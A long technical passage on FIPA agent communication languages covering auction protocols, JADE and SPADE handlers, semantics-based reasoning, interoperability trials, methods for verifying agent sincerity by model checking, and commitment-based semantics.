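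Suppose the auctioneer has a secret reserve price of 30, starts at 20 and goes up in steps of 5. X would pay up to 32 and Y up to 27. X bids at 20, Y at 25 and X at 30, and nobody bids at 35. Under FIPA's rule, the auctioneer sells the item if the last accepted price exceeds the reserve and keeps it if that price is lower. The rule does not cover this case, where the last accepted price equals the reserve.

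FIPA's diagram also does not show that the leading bidder normally stays silent at the next call because it has no reason to outbid itself. Poslad notes that it is unclear how best to specify this.

The Dutch auction takes its name from the flower markets in Holland. The auctioneer starts well above the expected value and lowers the price until somebody bids or the price reaches the reserve. Some markets let buyers take part of a lot. If the auctioneer offers five boxes of tulips and a buyer takes three, the auction continues for the other two at the next lower price. In a flower market, the first bid shuts out all others, but two agents may bid at almost the same time. FIPA therefore allows the auctioneer to reject a bid, but only to settle such a conflict. It doesn't specify how to choose between the bids, and advises agents to assume no more than "first come, first served".

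Neither auction protocol became a Standard. FIPA (2001) dates the first draft of the English auction to August 2000 and its Experimental status to February 2001. Vidal's *FIPA Specifications* describes an Experimental specification as approved and suitable for implementation. FIPA's November 2002 revisions did not cover the auction protocols, so their specifications lack the cancel sub-protocol. They also give no value for the `:protocol` parameter, so bidders and auctioneers from different teams would have to agree on one.

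### What the specifications leave open

FIPA ends each protocol specification with a warning that the protocol does not address asynchrony, nested protocols, unexpected termination or the effects of cancelling actions. For example, asynchrony can cause a `cancel` and a report to cross, and a winning courier that crashes on the road terminates the protocol unexpectedly.

Nesting comes up in ordinary conversations. Before j agrees to a delivery, it may need to ask i how heavy the box is. If j sends this question inside conversation `i-42`, it breaks the request protocol, and a strict initiator will answer `not-understood`. So j should open a new conversation under `fipa-query`, with its own identifier. FIPA provides no standard way to show that the two conversations are related, and i may still be waiting for a reply to its request while j waits for the weight.

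In the protocol library, FIPA concedes that following the protocols does not guarantee that agents can work together. The agents' developers still have to agree on how to handle things like timeouts and lost messages. This is a serious limitation for a standard meant to connect agents whose developers have never met.

Chopra (2025) told a W3C mailing list that FIPA's protocols capture only a handful of patterns, in informal notations such as UML, a family of diagrams for software design. Chopra was recommending a rival approach, in which developers specify protocols formally for agents that communicate asynchronously. The criticism of the notation is justified, because FIPA draws its protocols in an extension of UML, and a program cannot derive the rules of a conversation from such a drawing. The small number of patterns matters less, since FIPA never claimed that its list was complete.

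### The same act with different obligations

Under FIPA's contract net specification, proposals are binding, and the participant acquires a commitment once the manager accepts. The formula for `propose` contains only a conditional intention, so the commitment depends on the message's `:protocol` parameter being set to `fipa-contract-net`. Outside that protocol, the same `propose` binds its sender to different degrees.

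| Where an agent sends `propose` | What the sender owes after an acceptance |
|---|---|
| Contract net | It is committed to performing the task |
| Propose protocol | It "typically" performs the action |
| English auction | It need not pay until the auctioneer requests the purchase |
| Outside any protocol | Nothing, though it has declared a conditional intention |

In the English auction, the auctioneer completes the sale by starting a request protocol with the winner. A participant in that protocol may refuse the request, so the winning bidder could still refuse to complete the sale.

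Even in contract net, the commitment is limited. It binds B to deliver but not i to pay. B can end the conversation with a `failure`, and FIPA does not penalize this or assign anyone to record what B owed.

Other acts have similar mismatches. In the request protocol, j decides whether to accept or refuse, but the formula for `refuse` lets j refuse only an action it believes to be infeasible. A `cancel` in a protocol calls for the interaction to end and for an answer, but the act on its own only reports that the sender no longer has a particular intention.

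Poslad regards the protocols as a rudimentary social model, in which the meaning of an act depends partly on the roles of the agents in the conversation. This reading is reasonable, and it suggests that an agent inside a named protocol should follow the protocol's English text where it conflicts with the formula, because the other agents will expect it to. An agent that relied only on the formulas would not know that its bid was binding.

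## Building agents that use the language

A developer can treat the performative as a label that selects which code to run, or have the program infer from the formal definition what the sender believes and wants. Suppose courier j receives a customer's request for a delivery. If the program uses labels, it runs the code the developer wrote for requests. If it reasons from the definition, it concludes that the customer intends the delivery, decides whether to adopt that intention, and looks for an action that would fulfil it. According to Poslad, most developers use labels and take the meaning of each message from its place in the conversation.

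### Handlers in JADE

In JADE, a programmer writes an agent as a Java class and divides its work into behaviours, which are tasks that take turns to run. Incoming messages wait in a private queue. A behaviour picks out the ones it wants with a template, which can specify the act, the conversation identifier or other parameters. This behaviour lets courier j answer requests:

```java
public void action() {
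  ACLMessage msg = myAgent.receive(
      MessageTemplate.MatchPerformative(ACLMessage.REQUEST));
  if (msg == null) {
    block();
    return;
  }
  ACLMessage reply = msg.createReply();
  if (vanIsFree()) {
    reply.setPerformative(ACLMessage.AGREE);
  } else {
    reply.setPerformative(ACLMessage.REFUSE);
  }
  reply.setContent(describeAnswer(msg));
  myAgent.send(reply);
}
```

If no request is waiting, `block()` pauses the behaviour until another message arrives. `createReply()` addresses the answer and copies the conversation's labels into it. The developer has to write `vanIsFree` and `describeAnswer`. The code stores no beliefs and checks no preconditions, so j could send an `agree` without intending to deliver anything.

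JADE does not interrupt a running behaviour. If one behaviour spends a minute calculating a route, the agent's other behaviours must wait, unless the developer gives the slow one its own thread. JADE's simplest methods for searching the platform's directory of services also halt the whole agent until the directory replies.

For the standard protocols, JADE supplies behaviours that keep track of the conversation and call a method for each kind of message. The documentation of JADE's *ContractNetInitiator* describes the one for a contract net manager. If manager i used it to choose among the five couriers in the earlier example, the program would run as follows:

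| Event | Method that JADE calls |
|---|---|
| Manager i opens the bidding | `prepareCfps`, which returns the five calls |
| A, B and C send bids | `handlePropose`, once for each bid |
| D declines | `handleRefuse` |
| The 10:00 deadline passes | `handleAllResponses`, in which the program chooses a winner |
| E's bid arrives at 10:04 | `handleOutOfSequence` |
| B reports the delivery | `handleInform` |

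The program puts its acceptances and rejections in a list, and JADE sends them as soon as `handleAllResponses` finishes. By 10:04 the manager is waiting for B's report, so E's bid no longer fits the protocol. Under FIPA's specification, the manager should reject late bids automatically, but in JADE the programmer has to write the rejection. The methods for bids, refusals and reports do nothing until the programmer fills them in. To start a second round of bidding, the program calls `newIteration` with the revised calls.

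When two agents are on the same platform, JADE saves time by passing messages between them as Java objects, so neither agent has to produce or parse text (Bellifemine, Caire and colleagues, 2010, *JADE Programmer's Guide*). JADE converts a message to FIPA's format only when it leaves the platform. FIPA's first specifications made sending less efficient because they treated the transport service as an agent, so every message required a second message asking that agent to send it. FIPA later dropped this design.

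Bellifemine and colleagues promise compliance with FIPA's syntax and, "where possible", its semantics. The qualification is necessary because JADE can check the form of a message but not what the programmer's code "believes".

### Which platforms are still maintained

By 2007, Poslad counted between ten and twenty toolkits for FIPA agents. Five were open source, and of those only JADE was still alive.

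Among the open-source platforms, SPADE has the clearest record of recent work. It is written in Python and sends messages over XMPP, a chat protocol. SPADE's *History* lists four releases in 2025 and two more by 26 May 2026. One, in April 2026, added tools for building and parsing FIPA messages. Before that, developers attached the act and the other parameters to each message by hand. A separate add-on provides the request and contract net protocols, and it reached version 0.5.1 in March 2026 according to PyPI (2026), the Python package index.

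JADE now exists in two lines. According to the home page of the community version, the original team can no longer work on JADE, and the current contributors are two French academics. One of them, Herpson, gives the version as 4.5.3 in *Jade's reloaded*. That version was already available in 2021, when the contributors planned yearly releases. EnflexIT maintains the other line and has published version 4.6.1 through Maven Central, a public store of Java packages. Others still build on JADE. MvnRepository's *GitHub Extended Green Cloud* lists a library that adds rule-driven behaviours to it, last released in September 2025.

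PADE for Python and Mobile-C for C also provide FIPA message objects. For a new project, SPADE is the safer choice for developers who want regular updates, but JADE has far more ready-made support for FIPA's protocols.

### Reasoning from the definitions

Louis and Martinez developed an extension to JADE that lets an agent react to a message according to the message's formal definition. Poslad reports that they considered three options: a reasoning program for modal logic, though these were rarely available to the public; a general-purpose rule engine, which would have required translating FIPA's logic; and a rule engine of their own. France Telecom's add-on takes the third approach, using a loop to apply an ordered table of rules to formulas in SL.

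The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* follows an `inform` through the loop. Agent i tells agent j that the temperature is 10, written t here:

| Step | What j's program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records that i has sent the message | `Bⱼ Done(<i, inform (j, t)>)` |
| 2 | Derives what the act implies | `BⱼBᵢt`, `BⱼIᵢBⱼt` and `BⱼBᵢBⱼt` |
| 3 | Checks whether j accepts this belief from i | `Bⱼt`, if it does |
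| 4 | Finds no other rule to apply | It stores the remaining formulas as beliefs |

In step 2, the first formula comes from Property 5 (the sender is sincere) and the second from Property 4 (the sender intends the effect). If a formula is false, for example because the message is inconsistent, the loop stops and j sends a `not-understood` message.

The third formula in step 2 departs from FIPA's theory. It means that j believes that i believes that j has accepted the information, even if j has rejected it. When an agent sends an `inform`, its program likewise records at once that the receiver believes the content, though FIPA's rational effect does not guarantee this. If the network lost the message, agent i would not try again, because another rule discards any intention that the agent believes it has achieved.

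A `request` goes through the same second step, which produces the belief that i intends the action. The next rule determines whether j adopts that intention. If j adopts it, j acquires two intentions, to perform the action and to tell i that it intends to. One rule starts the action. Another searches j's list of acts for one whose rational effect matches the second intention, finds `agree`, and sends it, without the programmer having written any code for agreeing. If j does not adopt the intention, the same search normally leads to a `refuse`.

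When several acts have the right effect, the program uses their preconditions to choose between them. To make j believe a proposition, it finds `inform`, `confirm` and a `disconfirm` of the negation, then checks each one's preconditions against its stored beliefs. FIPA made the three acts mutually exclusive for this purpose.

Queries need no special code either, because they are requests for an `inform-if` or `inform-ref`. If i asks for the temperature, j adopts the intention to tell i, looks up the value in its stored beliefs and sends an `inform`. If j has no value, a rule near the end of the table has j tell i that it knows no way to achieve what i wanted. A question with `all` always gets an answer, because an empty set of matching objects is a valid answer.

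### What the programmer has to add

The simplest agent of this kind takes one line of Java:

```java
public class MyJSA extends SemanticAgentBase {}
```

This agent can remember what others tell it and answer questions about that information, but it does not understand the vocabulary. If another agent tells it that the temperature is 10 and later that it is 11, it may still answer 10 when asked for the temperature, because it does not know that the new value replaces the old one. It also cannot say whether the temperature is above 15, because it does not know how `temperature_gt` relates to `temperature`. The programmer supplies this knowledge by writing filters, which intercept beliefs as the agent stores them or looks them up.

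The agent also needs a description of each action it can perform outside the conversation. In the guide's example of putting on clothing, the precondition is that the agent is not wearing the item, and the effect is that the agent is wearing it. The programmer attaches the Java code that carries out the action.

Two more methods control whom the agent believes and whom it obeys. In the temperature demonstration, a sensor agent rejects anything other agents tell it about the temperature. A son agent adopts its mother's intentions and refuses everyone else's requests. These methods supply the rules of trust and cooperation that FIPA omitted from the library.

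The add-on has no planner. It can find a single act whose effect exactly matches a goal, but a programmer who wants longer plans has to provide a planner. Its reasoning is limited to simplifying formulas and comparing them with patterns, and it does not try to derive every consequence of the agent's beliefs. An agent built this way therefore violates axiom K, and so it can ask other agents for calculations.

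The add-on's developers could not implement some of FIPA's definitions as written. The guide explains in a later chapter that the formal semantics of `cfp` and `propose` give no way to compute a reaction, so the programmer has to write methods that choose which proposals to make and how to respond to them. Its introduction nevertheless lists `cfp` among the acts that need no programming. The developers also worked around what they call a bug in the specification. FIPA's formula makes `inform` the answer to a `cfp`, so the program checks whether the content has the form of a proposal and, if it does, sends a `propose` instead. They added an "unsubscribe" message because FIPA's `cancel` does not properly end a subscription under its formula. They left `proxy` and `propagate` for a later version.

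These repairs are good evidence that most of the library can drive a working program, but that the definitions for bargaining and for ending a subscription cannot do so as written.

### ARTIMIS on the telephone

ARTIMIS, the France Télécom system from which FIPA took its semantics, applied the same theory to spoken conversation. In their proposal to FIPA, Sadek and colleagues describe three main components. The first turns the caller's words into a communicative act with content in modal logic. The second, the "rational unit", draws conclusions from the act and plans a reply, which the third puts into natural language. Separate programs recognise and synthesise speech. The rational unit treats a human caller as another agent, so it can also communicate with software without using the language components.

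The system ran in the programming language Prolog on a Sun Ultra 1 workstation connected to a telephone line. France Télécom demonstrated it on a laboratory version of AGS, a directory of its voice services. The developers expected the design to make new services easier to add, because the rational unit would work out how to combine services without anyone having to specify how each new one related to the old ones.

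In the earlier hotel example, the agent finds its corrective answer by considering every combination of the three features requested (a bath, satellite television and a price under 300 francs), from none of them to all three. This gives eight descriptions of a double room, five of which match no available room. The agent reports only the two smallest failures, because they explain the other three. The number of descriptions doubles with each added feature, so a request with ten features would have 1,024.

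Sadek and colleagues say that the inference engine follows the theory "soundly and completely". If so, ARTIMIS kept to the formal definitions more closely than any label-based platform could. But this is the bidders' own account of a laboratory demonstration, which does not establish how often callers got what they wanted.

### What the trials tested

FIPA held tests in Seoul in January 1999 and in London in April 2001 to see whether different platforms could work together. JADE passed both. Poslad reports that JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS needed only minor changes before their "core functions" worked together. Poslad is not a neutral source, having co-written a paper on FIPA-OS, but the finding comes from trials with independently developed platforms.

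Between 2001 and 2003, the larger Agentcities project built a permanent network for testing FIPA agents and services, along with a test suite for the platforms. Nearly 150 agent systems joined the network. In a 2003 internet survey, Poslad identified 80 projects that reported using FIPA's specifications. This count measures interest in the standard as a whole, and could include projects that used only a few acts or their own content format.

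Agents need compatible parsers, addresses and protocols to pass a trial of this kind, but they don't need to believe what they assert. An agent that sent a temperature it believed to be false in a well-formed `inform` would pass as easily as an honest one.

Reports from individual projects are more informative about meaning. Developers in the European project FACTS (1998 to 2000) tested the standard on travel, electronic trading and audio-visual entertainment.

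| Project | What worked | What caused trouble |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS, travel | Agents took less work to connect, and the acts were intuitive and covered most needs | The IIOP transport did not work smoothly between vendors |
| FACTS, entertainment | – | Programmers found beliefs and intentions complex to build, and often could not tell intentions from desires |
| MARINER, load control in telephone networks | – | It was unclear whether the formal semantics was advice to developers or a set of conditions that agents had to meet |

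Poslad summarises all three. The travel developers could find the acts intuitive by relying on their English names and descriptions. The entertainment developers looked more closely at the formal semantics and found that conventional programmers struggled with it. FIPA made it easier to work from the names and descriptions when it published protocols that gave each act a clear role in a conversation. Greenwood's (2004) slides, *FIPA The Foundation for Intelligent, Physical Agents*, explicitly allow developers to define meaning for a whole protocol instead of for each act.

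The semantics add-on is better evidence that an agent can follow the definitions, because it checks an act's preconditions against the agent's stored beliefs before sending the message. An agent built with it will inform another agent only of things in its own stored beliefs. This guarantee covers only the sender's program, and a receiver cannot tell from the message whether the sender used the add-on.

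### Common failures and their symptoms

Examples in a platform's documentation matter because developers copy them. In the first example in SPADE's *Agent communications*, an agent sends the text "Hello World" in an `inform` and labels the content language OWL-S, a language for describing web services. The text is neither a proposition nor OWL-S. SPADE delivers it anyway, and the receiving agent in the next example just prints it. A receiver that tried to parse the content as OWL-S would fail.

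In a later example, an agent answers a message with a `confirm` whose content is `{"status": "ok"}`. The programmer evidently wants an acknowledgement, but FIPA's `confirm` is for a receiver that already thinks the proposition likely but is not certain of it. This makes no difference to a program that treats the act as a label, but a receiver that reasons about the act's meaning would conclude that the sender thought the receiver was unsure about the status.

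The table lists these and other mistakes with the symptoms that a developer is likely to see.

| Mistake | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents define an ontology's terms differently | No error, but the box goes to the wrong place | Compare definitions before connecting the agents |
| Free text or private JSON in the content | Works within one team; outsiders reply `not-understood` or ignore the message | Use a content language both sides can parse, and label it correctly |
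| Every message is an `inform` | One handler receives everything and has to guess the purpose from the content | Choose the act by its purpose and filter on it |
| An invented act, such as `query` | No template matches, and the sender waits until its timeout | Use `query-if` or `query-ref` |
| An empty handler for refusals or failures | The program appears to ignore the answer | Write code for every reply the protocol allows |
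| Ordinary JADE code removes an `inform` before the semantics add-on sees it | The agent does not know something that another agent has told it | Decide which messages each part of the program may take |

With the semantics add-on, the effect of an `inform` depends on its content. If the content is an ordinary proposition, the receiving agent stores it and does nothing else. If the content is that the sender intends an action, the agent treats the message much like a request. A developer who sends everything as an `inform` can therefore still prompt an action by expressing that intention, but if a customer only informs the courier that "a delivery is needed", the courier may never act on it.

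Ontologies also make it harder to combine two subjects in one message. Greenwood points out that the `:ontology` parameter applies to every term in the content, and describes separate ontologies for separate terms as future work. An agent asking about the weather and the roads needs an ontology that covers both, or it has to send two messages.

JADE includes tools for finding many of these faults. The Sniffer displays the messages between agents as a diagram, so a missing reply or an unexpected act is easy to spot. The Dummy Agent lets a developer write a message by hand and see how another agent responds. Neither tool can detect that two agents interpret `loc` differently, because every message looks correct.

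## Testing whether an agent obeys the definitions

Suppose seller agent i informs buyer j that plums cost 5 a box. To conform to FIPA's definition of `inform`, i must believe this. A tester must work out what i believed when it sent the message from the message itself and perhaps the program's source code.

FIPA requires an agent to support only one act, `not-understood`, but the agent must follow the definition of every act in the library that it uses. FIPA's rules call for checking that it does. FIPA left the question of how to demonstrate conformance to further work, and no later version of the library followed.

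### What a checkable definition needs

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats the precondition of an act as a specification for the sender's program. Whenever the program sends an `inform` with the content φ, it must be in a state in which it believes φ. For the observer, checking this is ordinary program verification, like proving that a program never divides by zero.

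A tester can rule out division by zero by finding the variable that holds the divisor and proving that it is never zero at that line. To check an `inform`, the tester has to find whatever in the program corresponds to `Bᵢφ`. The seller's program has variables, a database connection and a current position in the code, but FIPA provides no rule for deciding which of these are beliefs. Possible worlds do not help, because the standard does not define how to derive an agent's possible worlds from its Java program. Wooldridge concludes that nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's mental states to programs, so nobody could verify that a program had the right ones.

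Wooldridge solves this by replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program's local state is its position in the code and the values of its variables. Program i knows φ if φ is true in every situation in which i has its current local state. For example, if i's variable x holds 5, i knows that x is 5, because x is 5 in every situation in which i has that local state.

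Here is Wooldridge's example program, with the messages in words:

```
0: x := 5
1: if x = 5, go to 3
2: inform j that x is not 5
3: promise j not to inform it that x > 6 until x = 7
4: if x > 6, go to 7
5: x := x + 1
6: go to 4
7: inform j that x > 6
```

The program always skips line 2, which looks like a lie. Lines 4 to 6 raise x to 7 before the program reaches line 7, so by then i knows that x is greater than 6 and has kept its promise. The program therefore conforms. Wooldridge calls the proof for this eight-line program straightforward but "somewhat lengthy".

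Knowledge also differs from belief in that it cannot be false. A seller with an outdated database knows what its variable holds, but does not know what plums cost. FIPA's `inform` allows the seller to state a wrong price that it believes, but Wooldridge's does not. Wooldridge also leaves out FIPA's condition about the receiver's views. He offers his language as a proof of concept, not as a rival standard.

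### How hard the check remains

Even with a rule for attributing mental states, the check can take a long time. Wooldridge found it to be co-NP-complete for two example languages with conditions tied to program states, which means that every known method takes exponentially growing time in the worst cases. Trying every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables would involve about a billion cases, and ten more would multiply that by 1,024. Wooldridge's two languages use propositional logic, but full SL contains first-order logic, so no procedure can settle every case.

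*Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) cites Wooldridge's view that this complexity is a "major obstacle". It adds that three agent programming systems, Agent Factory, 2APL and 3APL, ignore the semantics altogether.

Attribution is the more serious of the two problems, because more computing power does not help a tester who has no rule for what counts as a belief. The computational problem is less serious because worst cases may be rare in practice, and a tester can often simplify a program before checking it.

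### Defining an act by its place in a protocol

In 1999, Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani published a semantics based on protocols. As *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) summarises it, an act gets its meaning from how agents may use it in protocols. A `request`, for instance, would be a message that an agent may answer with `agree`, `refuse`, `failure` or `inform`. A tester can check such a definition against a log of messages without knowing the agents' beliefs.

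Defining an `inform` by its place in a protocol leaves out much of what matters about it. At the end of FIPA's request protocol, courier j may inform i that it has delivered the box. This message occupies the same place whether or not the box has arrived. If that place were its whole meaning, a courier that lied about every delivery would still conform. Such a definition is useful for checking that a conversation runs in the right order, but a customer who needs true reports has to check them some other way.

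### Beliefs that exist only in the design

FIPA's annex allows an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in how its program is written, and a defender of the definitions can argue that its beliefs may be implicit too.

If the developer states the assumptions, this reply gives a tester something to check. For example, the developer might declare that the seller believes a price exactly when the price is in a certain table. The tester can then compare each `inform` with the table as it stood when the agent sent the message.

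The comparison is harder when an agent reasons. Botelho and colleagues describe an agent that stores the facts that Jonathan is a citizen and that Steve lives in Switzerland, along with a rule that anyone who lives somewhere is a citizen. The agent can answer that Steve is a citizen, although it has not stored that fact. To judge that answer, the tester has to repeat the inference from the data the agent had at the time.

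The developer might also choose a convenient rule. Suppose the seller keeps one table of prices to quote and another of prices to charge. If the developer declares the first table to be the agent's beliefs, every false quotation becomes sincere by definition. FIPA's text does not exclude this choice. A tester should insist that the agent's beliefs be read from the data that guides its other actions, here the prices it charges, because in FIPA's theory an agent also uses its beliefs to plan.

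### Agents with the same owner

A firm that owns all the agents can assume that they are sincere, because none of them gains by deceiving the others and the firm can read all the code.

This is a reasonable basis for running a closed system, but the system still needs tests. A courier program that reports a delivery as soon as the van leaves the warehouse violates the definition, even if nobody meant to deceive. A firm may also wrap an old program in new code that turns its output into agent messages. If nobody designed the old program with beliefs in mind, its owner can read every line and still not know what to compare the messages with.

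The assumption is also unavailable to agents from different firms, for which FIPA designed the language.

### Checking every run of a program

A model checker is a tool that tests whether a given property holds in every possible run of a program. In *Model checking for ACL compliance verification*, Huget and Wooldridge (2003) proposed using one to test whether agents comply with a communication language.

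In the longer account of 2006, Wooldridge and colleagues describe MABLE, a C-like programming language that gives each agent stored sets of beliefs, desires and intentions. These sets solve the attribution problem for MABLE programs, because an agent believes whatever is in its set of beliefs. A compiler translates the program and the properties to be tested into input for SPIN, an existing model checker.

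In the first test, two agents had three beliefs each, and each agent informed the other of one belief picked at random. The researchers checked the claim that whenever agent 1 is about to inform agent 2 that a is 10, agent 1 believes that a is 10. The claim held. They then deleted the line that gave agent 1 this belief but still allowed it to send the message, and the claim failed. When a claim fails, the checker returns a run that violates it, so the developer can see how the fault arises.

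MABLE can also enforce sincerity. The developer writes the preconditions of each act in a separate file. If the file requires the sender to believe the content, an agent without that belief waits, possibly forever, instead of sending the message.

The test covered only the sincerity half of the precondition of `inform`. MABLE can express beliefs about another agent's beliefs but has no operator for uncertainty, so a developer could check only part of the other half, which concerns the receiver's views.

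### What model checking costs

The second test used a contract net with a manager and two bidders, written in about 250 lines of code. Checking each of two properties took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor and 256 megabytes of memory. A modern computer would be much faster, but the number of possible combined states grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents with 1,000 local states each have up to a billion combined states, and five have up to a million billion. Beliefs about other agents' beliefs add still more states.

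A MABLE system also has to be closed, meaning it takes no outside input while it runs. To test a seller, the developer must write another agent to stand in for the market, and the result holds only for markets that behave like this agent.

The tester must also state the right property. The first property in the contract net test was that an advertised task always eventually goes to some agent. In the published program, the task has size 10 and each bidder receives a random capacity of 8, 10 or 15. If both bidders receive 8, both refuse and nobody gets the task, so this property should fail, although Wooldridge and colleagues describe verifying it.

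The second property, as described in English, was that an agent eventually performs the task for a different reward. Its formula only compares the offered reward, 5, with a variable that the manager's program sets to 65,535 before it processes the bids. The formula is therefore true in every run, even if nobody performs the task, so a model checker would confirm the formula without establishing the property.

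### Proving that a protocol works

Some properties of a conversation do not depend on how anyone programmed the agents. Paurobally and colleagues describe contract net as a set of states with the moves that each state allows, and attach beliefs and intentions to each state. They then prove three results:

- The conversation always ends.
- At the end, the manager and each contractor agree on whether the contractor has done its task.
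- In every state that several agents share, there is something that all of them believe.

The proof of the first result goes through the messages in order and shows that each one's effects make the next one possible. For example, an acceptance gives the contractor the belief its conditional proposal depended on, so it can then do the task.

This shows that a next step is always available, but not that an agent will take it. To handle inactive agents, the researchers assume that agents reply to messages, and they add a timeout to every open state, including the one in which a contractor is working. FIPA's contract net has no such timeout for a winning contractor that stops responding, so the proof applies only to the researchers' version. Developers who want the same result have to add the timeout.

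The proofs also assume that senders are sincere, that receivers believe what they are told and that every message arrives. Paurobally and colleagues call these assumptions implicit in FIPA ACL, but the second is not, because FIPA lets the receiver decide whether to believe an `inform`.

Suppose courier B falsely reports that it has delivered the box. The manager now believes the box has arrived, while B believes it has not, so the two no longer agree on the outcome. Such proofs help designers find faults in a protocol before anyone builds an agent for it, but they cannot replace a test of whether a particular agent is honest.

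### A false price

The seller's earlier message that plums cost 5 a box can help compare these methods. If the real price is 8, three different programs could have sent that message. The first stores the price as 8 and subtracts 3 to attract buyers. The second stores 5 because an update from its supplier never arrived. The third sends a fixed text written by its developer, without looking up a price.

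| Program | Does it conform? | Message log | Source code | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores 8, sends 5 | No | "The price is 5" | A line subtracts 3 before sending | Returns a run in which the agent believes 8 and sends 5 |
| Stores 5, sends 5 | Yes, it is an honest mistake | The same | No fault, because the error is in the data | The claim holds |
| Sends a fixed text | No, unless the developer can point to a belief | The same | The number has no link to any stored price | The claim fails if the model has no belief that the price is 5 |

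The log is identical in all three cases. Even if the buyer later learns the real price, it cannot tell a lie from a mistake.

A longer log is sometimes enough to prove a violation. If the seller tells j that the price is 5 and, at the same moment, tells another buyer that it is 8, at least one of the messages is insincere, because no agent believes both a proposition and its negation. If the messages are a few minutes apart, however, the seller may have changed its mind. An agent that informs j of a price and immediately asks a third agent whether that price is correct has probably broken a rule, because `query-if` requires the sender to have no view on the question. A log without contradictions does not prove that an agent was honest, because an agent can lie consistently.

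The tester can learn more from the source code if it is the version actually running. To see that the second program made an honest mistake, the tester also needs a record of the program's data at the time.

For the model checker, the tester has to rewrite the seller in MABLE. Shortened, the first program and the claim to check would look like this:

```
agent seller {
  assert((believe seller (price == 8)));
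  send(inform buyer of (price == 5));
}

claim
  []((happens seller send(inform buyer of (price == 5));)
     -> (believe seller (price == 5)));
```

The sign `[]` means "always", and `->` means "if … then". If the file of preconditions lets the agent send anything, the claim fails and the checker returns the run that violates it.

A dishonest developer could still get this program past the checker. A MABLE program can add any belief to its own set of beliefs, so just before sending the message it could replace its belief that the price is 8 with the belief that it is 5, then reverse the change. The claim would hold at the moment of sending. Model checking is therefore a good way for developers to find their own mistakes, but weak protection against a developer who wants to deceive the tester.

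The rewritten program may also differ from the one in use. Wooldridge and colleagues suggested generating Java code for JADE from checked MABLE programs. They expected to be able to claim "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)" that the result respected FIPA's semantics.

### What a tester can check today

A practical test should begin with the properties that anyone can observe and examine beliefs only where the circumstances allow it.

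1. Check the syntax. Parse every message the agent sends, and confirm that the content is of the right type for the act and in the language that `:language` names. Then send the agent a message with an unknown ontology, and confirm that it replies with `not-understood`.

2. Check the order of messages. List the acts that the protocol allows in each state, and compare the log with the list. In contract net, for example, a winning bidder may report success or failure but should not send an `agree`. Confirm that every message repeats the `:conversation-id`. The test partner should also send refusals, failures and cancellations, because a smooth conversation leaves most of the agent's code unused.

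3. Check the deadlines. Send a manager a bid after the time in its `:reply-by`, and confirm that it rejects the bid as late. In another run, send no answer at all, and confirm that the manager carries on with the other bidders. Measure the time by the manager's clock.

4. Search the log for contradictions, such as two incompatible `inform` messages from one agent at the same time. Before reporting a violation, rule out a change in the facts between the two messages.

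5. Check the mental preconditions if at least one of these conditions holds:
   - The tester controls the agent's only source of information. Set the price in its database to 8, ask for the price, and repeat with other values. If the answer is always 3 too low, look for the cause in the code.
   - The tester can see the agent's stored beliefs. Record them each time the agent sends a message, and compare them with the content. JADE's semantics add-on makes this easier because it stores beliefs explicitly.
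   - The system is small and closed. Write a model of it and run a model checker.

If none of these conditions holds, as is usual with a stranger's agent, the tester should record the agent's sincerity as untested.

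## Replacing private beliefs with public commitments

If nobody can check what an unfamiliar agent believes, one remedy is to define messages without referring to beliefs. In 1998 Munindar Singh argued that a language for independently owned agents should define each message by its public consequences, such as the obligations it creates. For example, someone who bids for an expensive item at Sotheby's is liable for the price even if they didn't mean to pay.

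Singh found that both KQML and FIPA's language, which he treated as ARCOL with a few softer conditions, define messages from the sender's private point of view. Builders must give their agents something that counts as beliefs and intentions, which rules out many practical designs. ARCOL also restricts how finished agents may behave, because they must tell the truth, believe one another and help one another. Singh rated KQML higher on this point because it makes no such demands. This criticism applies more to ARCOL than to the 2002 FIPA standard, which lets a receiver disbelieve an `inform` and ignore a `request`, though the standard still requires senders to be sincere.

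Singh also objected that a seller is not allowed to end a negotiation by informing the buyer, "Okay, so the price is $5," because the buyer already believes this. Restating the terms is a normal way to close a deal. Singh also wanted acts for permitting and forbidding, which neither language has.

In Singh's alternative, agents join a society with published rules for each role. A seller might have to answer every request for a price, quote all buyers the same price within a given period, and honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. The equal-price rule replaces sincerity with something buyers can check by comparing their messages.

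### What a commitment consists of

A social commitment is a publicly recorded obligation that one agent, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. Its content is what the debtor must bring about or what must be true, and it may take effect only once a condition is met. For example, a buyer may commit to paying a seller 250 euros if the seller delivers 50 boxes of plums.

| Event | What happens | Who or what causes it |
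|---|---|---|
| Created | The commitment comes into force, often with a condition | The debtor, by promising or accepting |
| Detached | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the content outright | Events |
| Discharged | The content comes true in time | Usually the debtor |
| Violated | The content turns out false, or the deadline passes | Events or the clock |
| Released | The creditor gives up its claim | The creditor |
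| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, if the rules allow it |

Fornara and Colombetti turn this life cycle into a data structure that a program can store and update. They use "cancel" to mean the table's "release", and they give the debtor no way to withdraw. If the condition fails, the commitment lapses.

Each content and condition has a time period, and may have to hold either throughout that period or only at some moment in it. For example, "The price will be 5 for a week" becomes false as soon as the price changes during that week, while "The plums will arrive this week" becomes false only if the week ends without a delivery.

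### The acts redefined

The definitions below shorten Fornara and Colombetti's notation. `Com` stands for a commitment and is followed by its state, debtor, creditor and content. It is not shortened to C because C stands for choice. A condition follows the vertical bar.

```
inform (i, j, p)      =  Com(active, i, j, p)
request (i, j, p)     =  Com(precommitment, j, i, p)
propose (j, i, p, q)  =  Com(precommitment, i, j, p | q)  and
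                         Com(conditional, j, i, q | i accepts)
```

When sender i uses `inform` to tell receiver j that p, i becomes committed to j that p is true. The definition has no precondition about anyone's beliefs, so the seller may repeat the agreed price. A sender may also use `inform` when it knows that the receiver has a view on p but not which view, a case that all three of FIPA's acts exclude.

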